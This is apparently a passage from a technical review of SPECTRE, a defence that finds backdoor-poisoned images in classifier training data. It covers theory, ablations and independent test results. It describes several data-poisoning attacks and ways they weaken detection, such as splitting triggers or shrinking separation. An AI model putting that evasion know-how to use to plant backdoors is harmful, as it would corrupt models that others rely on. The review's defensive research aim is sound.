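The SPECTRE paper tests whether the factor of 1.5 matters. For three pixel attacks, with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images, it varies the number of deleted images from zero to twice the number of poisoned ones. Deleting more images than were poisoned made little difference to the detection rate, so nearly all the poisoned images that SPECTRE could find were at the top of its ranking. A defender who knows ε could therefore use a smaller safety margin without missing many more poisoned images.

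This test changes only where the ranked list is cut off. It supports Hayase and colleagues' claim that the defence is not overly sensitive to the number of examples removed. But it does not put a wrong ε into the covariance filter or the two searches, so it gives little evidence of how well the defence works when the defender has to guess ε. A more informative test would fix ε at, say, 5% and run the whole pipeline against attacks of different sizes.

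### How later implementations set it

Later evaluations have mostly avoided guessing. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) set the budget at 1.5 times the true number of images carrying both the trigger and the attacker's label. That is fair for their purpose, which was to show that an attack can beat even a well-informed defender, but less suitable for predicting how SPECTRE would perform in use.

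Their comparison also favoured the defences in how it handled data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images). Augmentation can affect detection considerably, and a defender doesn't know in advance whether it will help, so they trained networks both with and without it. They then reported whichever result was better for the defence.

BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, replaces ε with a percentile. The documentation for its version of SPECTRE, *detection_pretrain.spectre*, lists no poison rate among the parameters. The program tries several values of k, keeps the best, and treats every example above the chosen percentile as poisoned. Choosing a percentile is much the same as choosing a poison rate. A threshold at the 90th percentile, for instance, flags a tenth of the examples even if none are poisoned.

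The documentation lists two other settings. One is the number of clean samples given to the defence, even though SPECTRE's threat model assumes the defender has none. The other is the layer from which to take the representations. Its size limits the range of k. The layer Hayase and colleagues used has 4,096 entries, while the last layer of the network in the latent-separability study has only 64.

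None of these implementations estimates ε from the data. Algorithm 3 chooses k by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest q, but this method would need some correction to work for ε, because a larger ε removes more examples, which makes Σ′ smaller and so raises q even when there is no poison.

### What happens when there is no poison

SPECTRE cannot report that a dataset is clean. Algorithm 4 always selects a class, and the detection step always deletes 1.5εn images from it, so an owner who screens every dataset will often delete images from clean ones. Activation clustering and SCAn, a 2021 detector that uses a small set of trusted images, can leave a dataset untouched if no class looks suspicious enough.

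Two studies by largely the same group ran these detectors on unpoisoned data. The latent-separability study used ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, and *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. The table shows the share of clean training images that each detector removed.

| Unpoisoned dataset and network | PCA defence | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
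|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 15.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 15.0% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 39.1% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

After retraining on the data SPECTRE had left, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.6% with ResNet-20. With ResNet-18, it fell from 94.1% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.0% to 95.9% on traffic signs. These losses are smaller than those from the PCA defence, but an owner whose data are usually clean would face them repeatedly. An average over ten classes may also understate the harm to one of them. In the ResNet-20 test, all 750 images SPECTRE removed came from a single class and made up 15% of its examples.

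The difference between 1.5% and 7.5% on the same dataset probably comes from the implementation rather than the network. A budget of 750 images is 1.5% of CIFAR-10, and 7.5% is five times that. The same pattern appears on poisoned data. With 150 poisoned images the budget is 225, so a perfect detector would delete 75 clean images, or about 0.2% of the clean data. Qi and colleagues report 0.2% for SPECTRE against all six standard attacks in the latent-separability study. In the ResNet-18 study, the rate against most attacks is 2.0%, as expected if the program deleted 225 images from each of five classes.

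If so, the ResNet-18 tests were more forgiving than the published algorithm, since SPECTRE could succeed without ranking the target class first. It also removed clean images as a result. The loss was largest with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image and which needs much more poison than most attacks. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed 22.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 images along with 88.7% of the poisoned ones, and accuracy after retraining was 87.4%, compared with 93.0% without a defence.

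Hayase and colleagues found that the target class had a clearly higher q than the other classes, at least for suitable values of k, so a defender might delete examples only when q exceeds a threshold. However, that threshold would have to depend on ε. If the defender assumes ε = 10% and SPECTRE removes the most extreme 15% of a clean Gaussian class along one direction, the whitened variance along that direction rises to about 1.9. The 125 poisoned images in the 50-dimensional example produce a variance of only 1.6, so a threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the clean class.

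## Theory: when robust whitening is guaranteed to help

Hayase and colleagues give one theoretical guarantee in the SPECTRE paper, taken from Diakonikolas and colleagues. It covers the estimate of the clean covariance but not the detection of poison. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) later used it to prove a theorem about detection. Both results require far more examples than a CIFAR-10 class contains.

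### The guarantee for the covariance estimate

Suppose that the clean representations are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance Σ, and that an attacker corrupts a share ε of the sample. If the sample size is at least of the order of d²/ε², multiplied by a power of log(d/ε), then with probability at least 9/10 the estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)).

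The product Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) is the estimated covariance in coordinates where the true covariance is the identity matrix I, so a perfect estimate would make the difference zero. The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. O(·) means "at most a constant times", and the theorem does not give the constant. If the constant were 1, the bound would be about 0.09 for ε = 2.5% and 0.23 for ε = 10%. With enough examples, the bound is the same for any dimension d.

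With an error of 0.09, the estimated variance in every direction is within 9% of the true clean variance, so whitening gives the clean examples a variance close to 1 in every direction. In the earlier 50-dimensional example, 125 poisoned images raise the variance along one direction to 1.6, which would stand out clearly. The Frobenius norm also limits the combined error across directions. If all 50 estimated variances were wrong by the same proportion, each could be off by at most about 1.3%. This limit helps the QUE score, which gives extra weight to any direction with inflated variance.

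Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a companion result that bounds the error of the estimated mean by O(ε√log(1/ε)), or about 0.05 standard deviations for ε = 2.5%. It holds for data whose covariance is the identity, so it applies to the examples after whitening.

The theorem holds even if the attacker can delete clean points as well as add poisoned ones. Most backdoor attacks don't delete any; an attacker who adds mislabelled truck images to the deer class, for example, keeps all the real deer. The assumption about the clean data is harder to satisfy. The result for the mean extends to sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the covariance theorem applies only to Gaussian data.

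Hayase and colleagues call this the best known guarantee for estimating a mean and covariance together, but *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) had already described an efficient method whose error is optimal up to a constant factor, and this removes the logarithm from the bound. The logarithm is only 3.7 for ε = 2.5%, so removing it matters much less than the number of examples.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

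The table gives d²/ε² for several cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third row corresponds to the two-pixel attack with 31 images, for which SPECTRE worked well only when it used at least 85 dimensions.

| Dimensions | ε | Examples needed, d²/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 40,000 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 4 million |
| 85 | 0.62% | 188 million |
| 4,096 | 10% | 1.7 billion |

By this formula, the 5,000 clean images in a CIFAR-10 class would be enough for seven dimensions at ε = 10% but only one at ε = 2.5%. Hayase and colleagues project the data down to k dimensions, but the values of k they use are still too large for the guarantee to cover their experiments.

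The logarithms widen the gap. The SPECTRE paper includes a factor of log⁵(d/ε), which is about 4,200 even for the first row and would raise the number of examples required from 40,000 to 167 million. The requirement also includes an unspecified constant.

These figures are sufficient for the proof, and the method may work with fewer examples. Much of the requirement comes from ordinary sampling error. The covariance of n clean Gaussian examples has a Frobenius error of about d/√n, so reducing the error to ε takes about d²/ε² examples even without an attacker. SPECTRE is less sensitive to this error than the formula suggests, because it whitens the same examples it uses to estimate the covariance. The estimate therefore needs to be close to the covariance of the clean examples in the class, even if that differs from the covariance of the wider distribution.

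Diakonikolas and colleagues' synthetic tests are encouraging on that measure, because they produced near-perfect estimates from only 0.5d/ε² examples. For 100 dimensions and ε = 5%, this is 20,000 examples, while d²/ε² would be 4 million.

Small samples are a bigger problem for the filter itself. It searches for a quadratic polynomial with unusually large variance, and in 50 dimensions there are 1,275 independent ones. Pairing the examples leaves about 2,500 points. For clean Gaussian data, every polynomial has a true variance of 1, but the largest sample variance would be about 2.9, according to a standard approximation from random matrix theory, (1 + √(1275/2500))². In the earlier two-dimensional example, the poison gave its polynomial a true variance of 2.25. A variance of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance in 50 dimensions, and the filter could easily discard clean images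 instead.

### Later results on small amounts of poison

SPECTRE mainly needs a roughly correct estimate of the variance in each direction, which is less accuracy than the theorem provides. The spectral norm measures the error in such an estimate. In principle, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) examined whether efficient algorithms need more, and Hayase and colleagues cite it as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to succeed with d^1.99 examples.

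That barrier applies when ε stays fixed as d grows. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) showed that small amounts of poison are easier to handle. Its algorithm estimates the variance in every direction to within 10% from about ε²d² + d examples, up to slowly growing factors, while earlier efficient methods needed about εd². The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better when ε is above roughly 1/√d. With 50 dimensions, that threshold is about 14%, and most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 fall below it.

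For a relative error of a, the term ε²d² becomes ε²d²/a⁴, and ordinary sampling error adds about d/a² examples. In the 50-dimensional example, an error of 20% would be just small enough, because a harmless direction could have a whitened variance of up to 1.2, while the poisoned direction would have at least 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. With ε = 2.5%, this takes roughly 980 + 1,250 = 2,230 examples, fewer than a CIFAR-10 class contains. The calculation ignores constants, and the proof is for a different and much slower algorithm than SPECTRE's. Still, the calculation suggests that detection does not fundamentally require the four million examples in the table.

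*A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) gives a faster algorithm. It needs a number of examples nearly proportional to d when ε is below about 1/√d, but fails badly above that level. It also works for some heavy-tailed data at smaller ε. If only the fourth moments are bounded, ε must be below about d^(−3/4), or 5% for 50 dimensions. Tolerating heavy tails could help SPECTRE, whose robust estimator had trouble with extreme values in the lower-ranked directions. However, the main theorems only guarantee a relative error of at most 1/2, which is too coarse for the 50-dimensional example because whitening could then give a harmless direction more variance than the poisoned one.

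### A theorem about detection

Wang and colleagues describe their result as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance estimation. They study federated learning, where a server trains a shared model on data held by many clients. Each point in their analysis is one client's averaged representation, but the proof does not depend on what each point represents, so the points could also be individual images.

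Let s be the share of points poisoned. The theorem assumes that the clean and poisoned points are drawn independently from two Gaussian distributions, with means μ_c and μ_p and covariances Σ_c and Σ_p. In every direction, the variance of the poisoned points must be at most ξ times that of the clean ones, where ξ is less than 1. The number of points must be at least on the order of d²/s³, with extra logarithmic factors, and s must be small.

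The last condition concerns the separation

ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(μ_p − μ_c)‖,

which is the distance between the two means after whitening with the clean covariance. For any positive integer m, there are constants c and c′ such that, if

ρ ≥ c√(log(1/s) + ξ),

then with probability 9/10 the poisoned share after filtering is at most c′sᵐ. A larger m requires a larger c, and so more separation. For s = 2.5% and m = 3, the bound is 0.0016% times c′. Unless c′ is large, this is less than one image in a class of 5,000.

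The proof has four main steps:

1. After robust whitening, the covariance of all the points is close to (1 − s)I + sΣ̃_p + s(1 − s)Δ̃Δ̃ᵀ. Here Σ̃_p is the whitened covariance of the poison and Δ̃ is the whitened difference between the means. The guarantee from Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps the error below a constant times s log(1/s).
2. The term with Δ̃ adds a variance of about sρ² along the line between the two groups. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a disturbance of a given size can turn a matrix's top eigenvector. It shows that the top principal direction is close to Δ̃ when ρ² is large compared with log(1/s) + ξ.
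3. The filter scores each point by its squared coordinate along this direction and removes 1.5 times as many points as are poisoned. At least a third of the removed points must therefore be clean, so the cutoff lies in the tail of the clean distribution, at most a constant times √log(1/s) from its centre.
4. The centre of the poisoned points is at least ρ/2 away along the same direction. With enough separation, only a tiny part of their distribution falls below the cutoff.

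In the second step, the signal, sρ², and the error, s log(1/s), both contain a factor of s. This factor cancels, so the required separation hardly grows as the attack gets smaller. The sufficient condition that Tran and colleagues proved for the PCA defence requires a separation of √(6/s) standard deviations, which grows much faster.

| Poisoned share s | PCA condition, √(6/s) | Robust condition, √ln(1/s), before multiplying by c |
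|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.6% | 31.6 | 2.3 |

The constant c is unknown, so only the growth rates of the last two columns can be compared. From the first row to the last, the PCA requirement quadruples while the robust one increases by about half. The units also differ, because the PCA condition measures distance against the largest standard deviation in any direction, while ρ takes account of the clean spread along the line between the groups. Poison that lies in a direction where the clean data varies little can therefore satisfy the robust condition even when it is far from satisfying the PCA condition.

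The theorem needs even more data than the covariance guarantee. For d = 50 dimensions and a poisoned share s of 2.5%, d²/s³ is 160 million samples. Wang and colleagues' own federated experiments keep 32 dimensions, for which the formula gives about 300,000 samples at a poisoned share of 15%, but each round has only 50 clients.

The proof also covers a simplified version of the algorithm. This version estimates the covariance in all d dimensions, without first projecting onto k directions chosen from contaminated data. It scores points along the top direction alone, which corresponds to α = ∞ in the QUE score, whereas SPECTRE uses α = 4. Dong and colleagues proved guarantees for QUE scoring when it is used to estimate a mean, but they supported its use for detecting outliers only with experiments.

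A retrained network may still have a backdoor even when little poison remains in its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore add a corollary about a two-layer network whose training stops early. If the poisoned share is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of classes, the network gives the correct label with high probability even when the trigger is present. The limit is 2.8% for ten classes. The corollary assumes that the clean inputs form tight clusters with one label each, and that the gaps between clusters are larger than the trigger. It does not cover SPECTRE's CIFAR-10 experiments, which retrain a 32-layer network for the full schedule.

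### Why the estimate must be robust

Wang and colleagues construct a dataset that satisfies their assumptions but defeats two simpler filters. The clean points are centred at zero and have variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the variance is δσ² for some small δ. All the poisoned points lie at the same place, a distance a from the centre along u. The separation is therefore a/(σ√δ), and a small enough δ makes it as large as the theorem requires. (The condition on δ printed in the paper leaves out σ, so anyone following the construction should shrink δ as σ grows.)

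If the defender skips whitening, the top principal direction becomes almost perpendicular to u as σ increases. The poisoned points lie near the centre along that direction, so the filter removes only clean points. With 125 poisoned points among 5,000 clean ones, removing 187 clean points would raise the poisoned share from 2.44% to 2.53%. A QUE score with a finite α would also fail, because it would give u the least weight and the poisoned points have no spread in any other direction.

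Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the points fails because, as noted earlier, every direction then has variance 1. The top principal direction is therefore arbitrary. In 50 dimensions, the squared cosine of its angle with u is typically about 1/50, so the poisoned points again look ordinary.

This second argument depends on scoring along a single direction. If the defender scored points by squared length instead, each poisoned point would score at most (1 − s)/s, which is 40 in this example. Clean points in 50 dimensions would average about 50, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the poison would still be hidden. But in 20 dimensions the clean average would be about 20, and the poisoned points would stand out. Non-robust whitening can therefore work, particularly with few dimensions and little poison.

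### Whether real representations meet the assumptions

Neither theorem shows that a trained network produces the required kind of representations, and Hayase and colleagues' measurements suggest that it often does not. They found that the clean data had heavy tails. They also found that the poisoned representations in a two-pixel attack with 500 images split into several clusters after whitening, so a single Gaussian would describe them poorly.

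The theorem assumes that the poisoned representations vary less than the clean ones in every direction. The one-pixel attack with 500 images conflicts with this assumption, because its poisoned representations varied widely along many directions. Scoring along the top direction, the method that the theorem analyses, missed 118 images in this attack. That direction was misaligned by 35.7 degrees, which would not break the proof on its own because the proof allows an angle of up to about 60 degrees. The large spread of the poisoned images is a more likely cause of the misses.

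Independence is also doubtful, because the network learns its representations from the same images that the defender later examines, and adding poisoned images changes the representations of the clean ones. The theorems' success probability of 9/10 applies to one run with fixed settings, but SPECTRE may compare 1,000 runs on CIFAR-10 to choose the class and the number of dimensions.

The separation ρ is also an assumption. It depends on the attack and on how the network learns it, and neither theorem rules out an attacker making ρ small, as some later attacks try to do. If an attacker reduced ρ to two clean standard deviations, 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones would raise the variance along the separating direction by only about 0.1. The covariance guarantee allows roughly that much error at ε = 2.5% with a constant of 1, so even with millions of examples it would not ensure that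 the poisoned direction stood out.

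## The authors' experiments on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 class is far too small for the theoretical guarantees to apply, so the evidence for SPECTRE at this scale is experimental. Hayase and colleagues tested it against three kinds of attack. When the attacker's target class was deer, SPECTRE found nearly all the poisoned examples in every attack that worked well. With other target classes, it missed most of the poisoned examples in some attacks.

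### The test set-up

Hayase and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network, for 200 passes through the data. They planted between 15 and 500 images, so ε ranged from 0.3% to 10%. In two of the three kinds of attack, the planted images were trucks labelled "deer". After using each defence to remove suspicious images, they retrained the network and measured how often it classified triggered test images as deer. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% whichever defence they used.

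The experiments compared SPECTRE with the PCA defence and activation clustering. Each method deleted 1.5εn images in total, which is more favourable to the PCA defence than its original form, which deletes that many from every class.

The comparison with clustering is harder to judge. An oracle identified the more heavily poisoned cluster, but the method then deleted 1.5εn images from it at random. A defender could instead delete the whole cluster, losing the clean images in it. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, only 11 of the 187 deleted images were poisoned, so the cluster was about 94% clean, and deleting all of it would have removed many clean images.

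Hayase and colleagues gave every defence the true number of poisoned images. They trained one network on each poisoned dataset and retrained once for each defence, so they did not directly measure how much the results vary from run to run.

### Pixel attacks with one, two or three triggers

The first trigger was a single dark red pixel at a fixed position. During training, random flips and crops can move it to up to 162 positions, about 16% of the image, so the network probably learns to respond to the colour in many places.

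Hayase and colleagues also used m-way attacks with two or three pixels. The idea comes from *DBA*, a 2020 paper on an attack on federated learning in which several malicious participants each plant part of a trigger.

Splitting the poison among several triggers weakens its spectral signature. In the earlier 50-dimensional example, 125 poisoned images raised the variance along one direction to 1.6. If the attacker split them into three groups that shifted in perpendicular directions, each group would raise the variance along its own direction to only about 1.2. Real groups probably share part of their shift, because the network is trained to give them all the same label, so the signature should weaken less than this. The attack remains almost as effective, because the three pixels reinforce each other at test time.

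The table shows the attack success rate without a defence and after retraining with each one.

| Pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | PCA defence | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
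| 2 | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

The PCA defence removed the backdoor in only one of the nine attacks, the one with a single trigger and 500 poisoned images. It failed when a second pixel was added, even with the same number of poisoned images. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine attacks. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 122 of them, while the PCA defence removed none.

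Some other differences in the table are hard to interpret. With 125 images, the two-pixel attack succeeded only 10.6% of the time, while the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks each succeeded more than 60% of the time. There is no obvious reason why two pixels should work so much worse than one, and the difference may be due to chance in a single training run.

The one-pixel attack raises a similar question, because its success rate rose from 62.7% after the PCA defence had deleted only genuine deer. Losing clean examples of the target class might strengthen a backdoor, but the 187 deleted deer were less than 4% of the class. Clustering left 114 poisoned images in the same attack and 125 in the attack that began with 500, and the retrained networks had success rates of 84.2% and 82.0%. The original 62.7% may therefore have been unusually low. This does not undermine the main finding, because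 run-to-run variation of 20 points could not explain nine results near zero.

### Periodic attacks

A periodic attack adds a faint wave to the whole image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced this trigger for traffic signs. They added the value

v(i, j) = A sin(2πjf/w)

to the pixel in row i and column j, where A is the amplitude, f is the number of waves across the image and w is its width in pixels. Hayase and colleagues set A = 6 and f = 8. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the trigger changes successive columns by 6, 0, −6 and 0, then repeats. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, which makes this very hard to see. In the two-way version, half of the poisoned images carry vertical stripes and half carry horizontal ones, and test images carry both.

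Barni and colleagues kept the labels correct, but they needed much more poison as a result. They altered 20% of the target class in the traffic-sign tests. In similar tests on handwritten digits, with a gradual change in brightness as the trigger, the attack's success rate fell quickly when they altered less than 20%. Hayase and colleagues planted mislabelled trucks, and 125 of them were enough for a success rate of 91%.

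| Waves | Poisoned images | No defence | PCA defence | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

These are the clearest of the retraining results. All six attacks worked well without a defence, and the PCA defence never lowered the success rate by more than 1.3 percentage points. It failed even with 500 poisoned images and one trigger, so the amount of poison alone doesn't determine whether the poisoned images stand out along the top principal direction. SPECTRE missed 7 of the 500 poisoned images in the first attack, too few to preserve the backdoor.

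### Clean-label attacks

A dataset's owner might catch mislabelled trucks without SPECTRE. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a dataset with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. Of the 300 images whose labels least matched the classifier's predictions, about 20 were poisoned and visibly mislabelled, which would be enough to show anyone who found them that something was wrong with the data.

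Turner and colleagues' own attack avoids this by using only images that look correctly labelled. Simply adding a trigger to real pictures of the target class does not work. Even when they added it to a quarter of the pictures in the class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten target classes. A network can recognise these pictures from their ordinary features, so learning the trigger hardly reduces its training error.

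The attacker therefore makes the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. Turner and colleagues did this in two ways:

- **Adversarial perturbation.** The attacker makes small changes to the pixels that maximise the error of a separately trained network. A limit on the size of the changes keeps the picture recognisable to a person. The ℓ2 version limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, while the ℓ∞ version limits the change to any single value.
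- **Interpolation.** The attacker uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. After finding the inputs that make it reproduce a picture of the target class and a picture of another class, the attacker generates a new image from an input part of the way between them.

For the ℓ2 version, Turner and colleagues chose a limit of 300. If the changes were spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each would change by about 5. Every image they inspected still matched its label.

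They also confirmed that the trained network relied on the trigger. It classified the poisoned training images correctly, but its error on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training. Adversarial perturbation worked better than interpolation, perhaps because the interpolated images are blurry. A blurry image has few features that conflict with the trigger, so a network can fit it by learning only a weak response to the trigger. The features of real images then override that response at test time.

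The trigger was a small black-and-white pattern. Random crops and flips made it almost useless in a single corner, so Turner and colleagues put it in all four. Hayase and colleagues used this four-corner version, with deer as the target class. The table shows how many poisoned images each defence removed.

| Method | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | PCA defence | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
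| ℓ2 | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| ℓ2 | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| ℓ2 | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| ℓ∞ | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| ℓ∞ | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| GAN | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine attacks. The ℓ2 attack with 62 poisoned images is the best evidence for the method at low poison rates, because those images made up only 1.2% of the class and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. For both kinds of perturbation, the PCA defence found all the poisoned images when there were 250, but at most one when there were 125.

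Hayase and colleagues did not retrain the network in these tests. Retraining would have added little for SPECTRE, because the training data it left contained no images with the trigger. It could have changed the comparison with other defenses, though, since clustering missed only 5 of the 250 poisoned images in one ℓ∞ attack, probably too few to sustain the backdoor.

With even less poison, SPECTRE sometimes removed none of the poisoned images, as in the three-pixel attack with 31 images mentioned earlier, but those attacks barely worked. The network may have hardly learned to respond to the trigger, which would explain both the weak attacks and the missed images, since the trigger then couldn't shift the images' representations very far.

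### Which steps are necessary

To test whether whitening and robust estimation were both necessary, Hayase and colleagues ran two reduced versions of SPECTRE on 18 of the attacks. One applied the QUE score without whitening the data, and the other whitened the data with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, including the poisoned images. Both kept the search for the number of dimensions. The table gives the number of images each version removed when there were 125 poisoned images.

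| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening (SPECTRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Two waves | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label, ℓ2 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label, GAN | 79 | 124 | 125 |

(The main results list 122 removed images for the one-pixel attack, a difference too small to matter.)

The QUE score by itself did not help against the pixel and periodic attacks of this size. The twelve pixel and periodic attacks used 3,500 poisoned images in total. The version without whitening removed 36% of them, ordinary whitening removed 67% and SPECTRE removed 99%. Robust estimation accounts for about half of SPECTRE's improvement over the version without whitening.

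Ordinary whitening hides the direction of the poison, so the QUE score should behave much like squared length, which can still work when there are few dimensions. The results are consistent with this, although Hayase and colleagues do not report which dimensions the search chose for each version.

For the clean-label attacks, ordinary whitening did almost as well as the full method. Across six attacks, it missed 12 of 1,750 poisoned images, while SPECTRE missed none. The perfect scores in the clean-label table are therefore good evidence for whitening but little evidence for the robust estimator, which is the more complicated part of the algorithm. The evidence for the estimator comes from the pixel and periodic attacks, particularly the two-wave attack in the table, where ordinary whitening found none of the poisoned images.

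Ordinary whitening sometimes removed slightly fewer poisoned images than no whitening. In the attack with two waves and 500 poisoned images, it removed 407, compared with 457 without whitening. SPECTRE removed at least as many as either reduced version in all 18 attacks.

### Other pairs of classes

All of these results are for attacks on the deer class. In an appendix, Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of source and target classes, and the results were much less consistent.

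SPECTRE still caught the one-pixel attacks, whereas with 125 poisoned images the PCA defence missed most of the poison for eight of the nine pairs. The improvement at low poison rates therefore extends beyond trucks and deer, at least when there is only one trigger.

Against the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed fewer than half of them for five of the nine pairs, and for three of those five it removed 0, 1 and 0 images. It had removed 123 in the same attack on trucks and deer, so in total it found at least half of the poison for only five of the ten pairs.

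The three lowest results are worse than guessing. Deleting 187 images at random from a class of 5,125 would remove between four and five of the poisoned ones on average. SPECTRE must have given these poisoned images lower scores than typical clean images. That could happen if the robust estimator underestimated the clean variance along a harmless direction, and the poisoned images varied less along it than the clean ones.

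Such an error is more likely to matter when the signature is weak. Hayase and colleagues attribute the PCA defence's failures in the main tests to a weak signature, which gets weaker as the attacker uses more triggers or fewer images. This attack does both, so the same explanation plausibly applies to SPECTRE. In the split version of the 50-dimensional example, each poisoned direction had a variance of about 1.2, and underestimating the clean variance along a harmless direction by 20% would be enough to hide it. A weak signature would not by itself explain why deer were easier than other classes. The classes may differ in how far their clean representations depart from a Gaussian distribution, which affects the estimator.

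Given these results, the SPECTRE paper's conclusion that the defence is "successful in all regimes we tested on" is too strong as a statement about detection. The abstract makes the narrower claim that SPECTRE completely removes backdoors "whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful", which allows it to miss poisoned images when the attack fails. But a defender could not safely assume that a three-pixel attack with 125 images would fail, since it succeeded 62% of the time on trucks and deer.

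For some pairs of classes, the attack success rate after retraining also shows less exactly whether a backdoor has survived. Trucks rarely look like deer, so a success rate near zero is a reasonable goal for that pair, but other classes are easier to confuse. In one of the attacks that Tran and colleagues tested, a network trained on clean data already classified 8% of the triggered images as cats. A perfect defence would still leave a success rate of about 8%, so the number of poisoned images removed is a better measure for such pairs.

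The choice of deer for the main experiments may have made SPECTRE look more reliable than it is. Hayase and colleagues followed much of Tran and colleagues' set-up, and nothing suggests that they picked deer because it gave good results. However, they compared values of α on attacks against deer and then used the best one everywhere, so at least this setting may suit deer better than other classes. They tested ten of the 90 possible pairs of source and target classes in CIFAR-10. That is too few to estimate how often a three-pixel attack would escape detection, but five of the ten results were poor, so such failures are probably not rare.

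## Independent tests on standard attacks

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on one dataset, against attacks they selected. Other groups have since tried it on more attacks, including many designed without SPECTRE in mind. On CIFAR-10, their results are nearly as good as the original results. On traffic signs, detection ranges from 0% to 100%, and much of this variation probably comes from the rule each implementation uses to choose which classes to clean.

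### CIFAR-10

In their latent-separability study, Qi and colleagues ran six standard attacks against a ResNet-20 network. Each attack planted 150 images, 3% of a class, and the target class was airplanes instead of deer. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers:

- BadNets adds a small patch.
- Blend mixes a second picture into the whole image at 20% opacity.
- Dynamic and ISSBA generate a different trigger for each image.
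- CL is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.
- TaCT, which comes from the same 2021 paper as the SCAn detector, works only on images from one source class. The attacker also adds the trigger to some images from other classes but leaves their labels correct, so the network learns to respond to the trigger only when it also sees features of the source class.

The table shows detection rates averaged over three training runs, and the attack success rate before and after using SPECTRE.

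| Attack | PCA defence | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success rate before | Success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| Dynamic | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 7.7% |
| ISSBA | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| CL | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
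| TaCT | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 1.7% |

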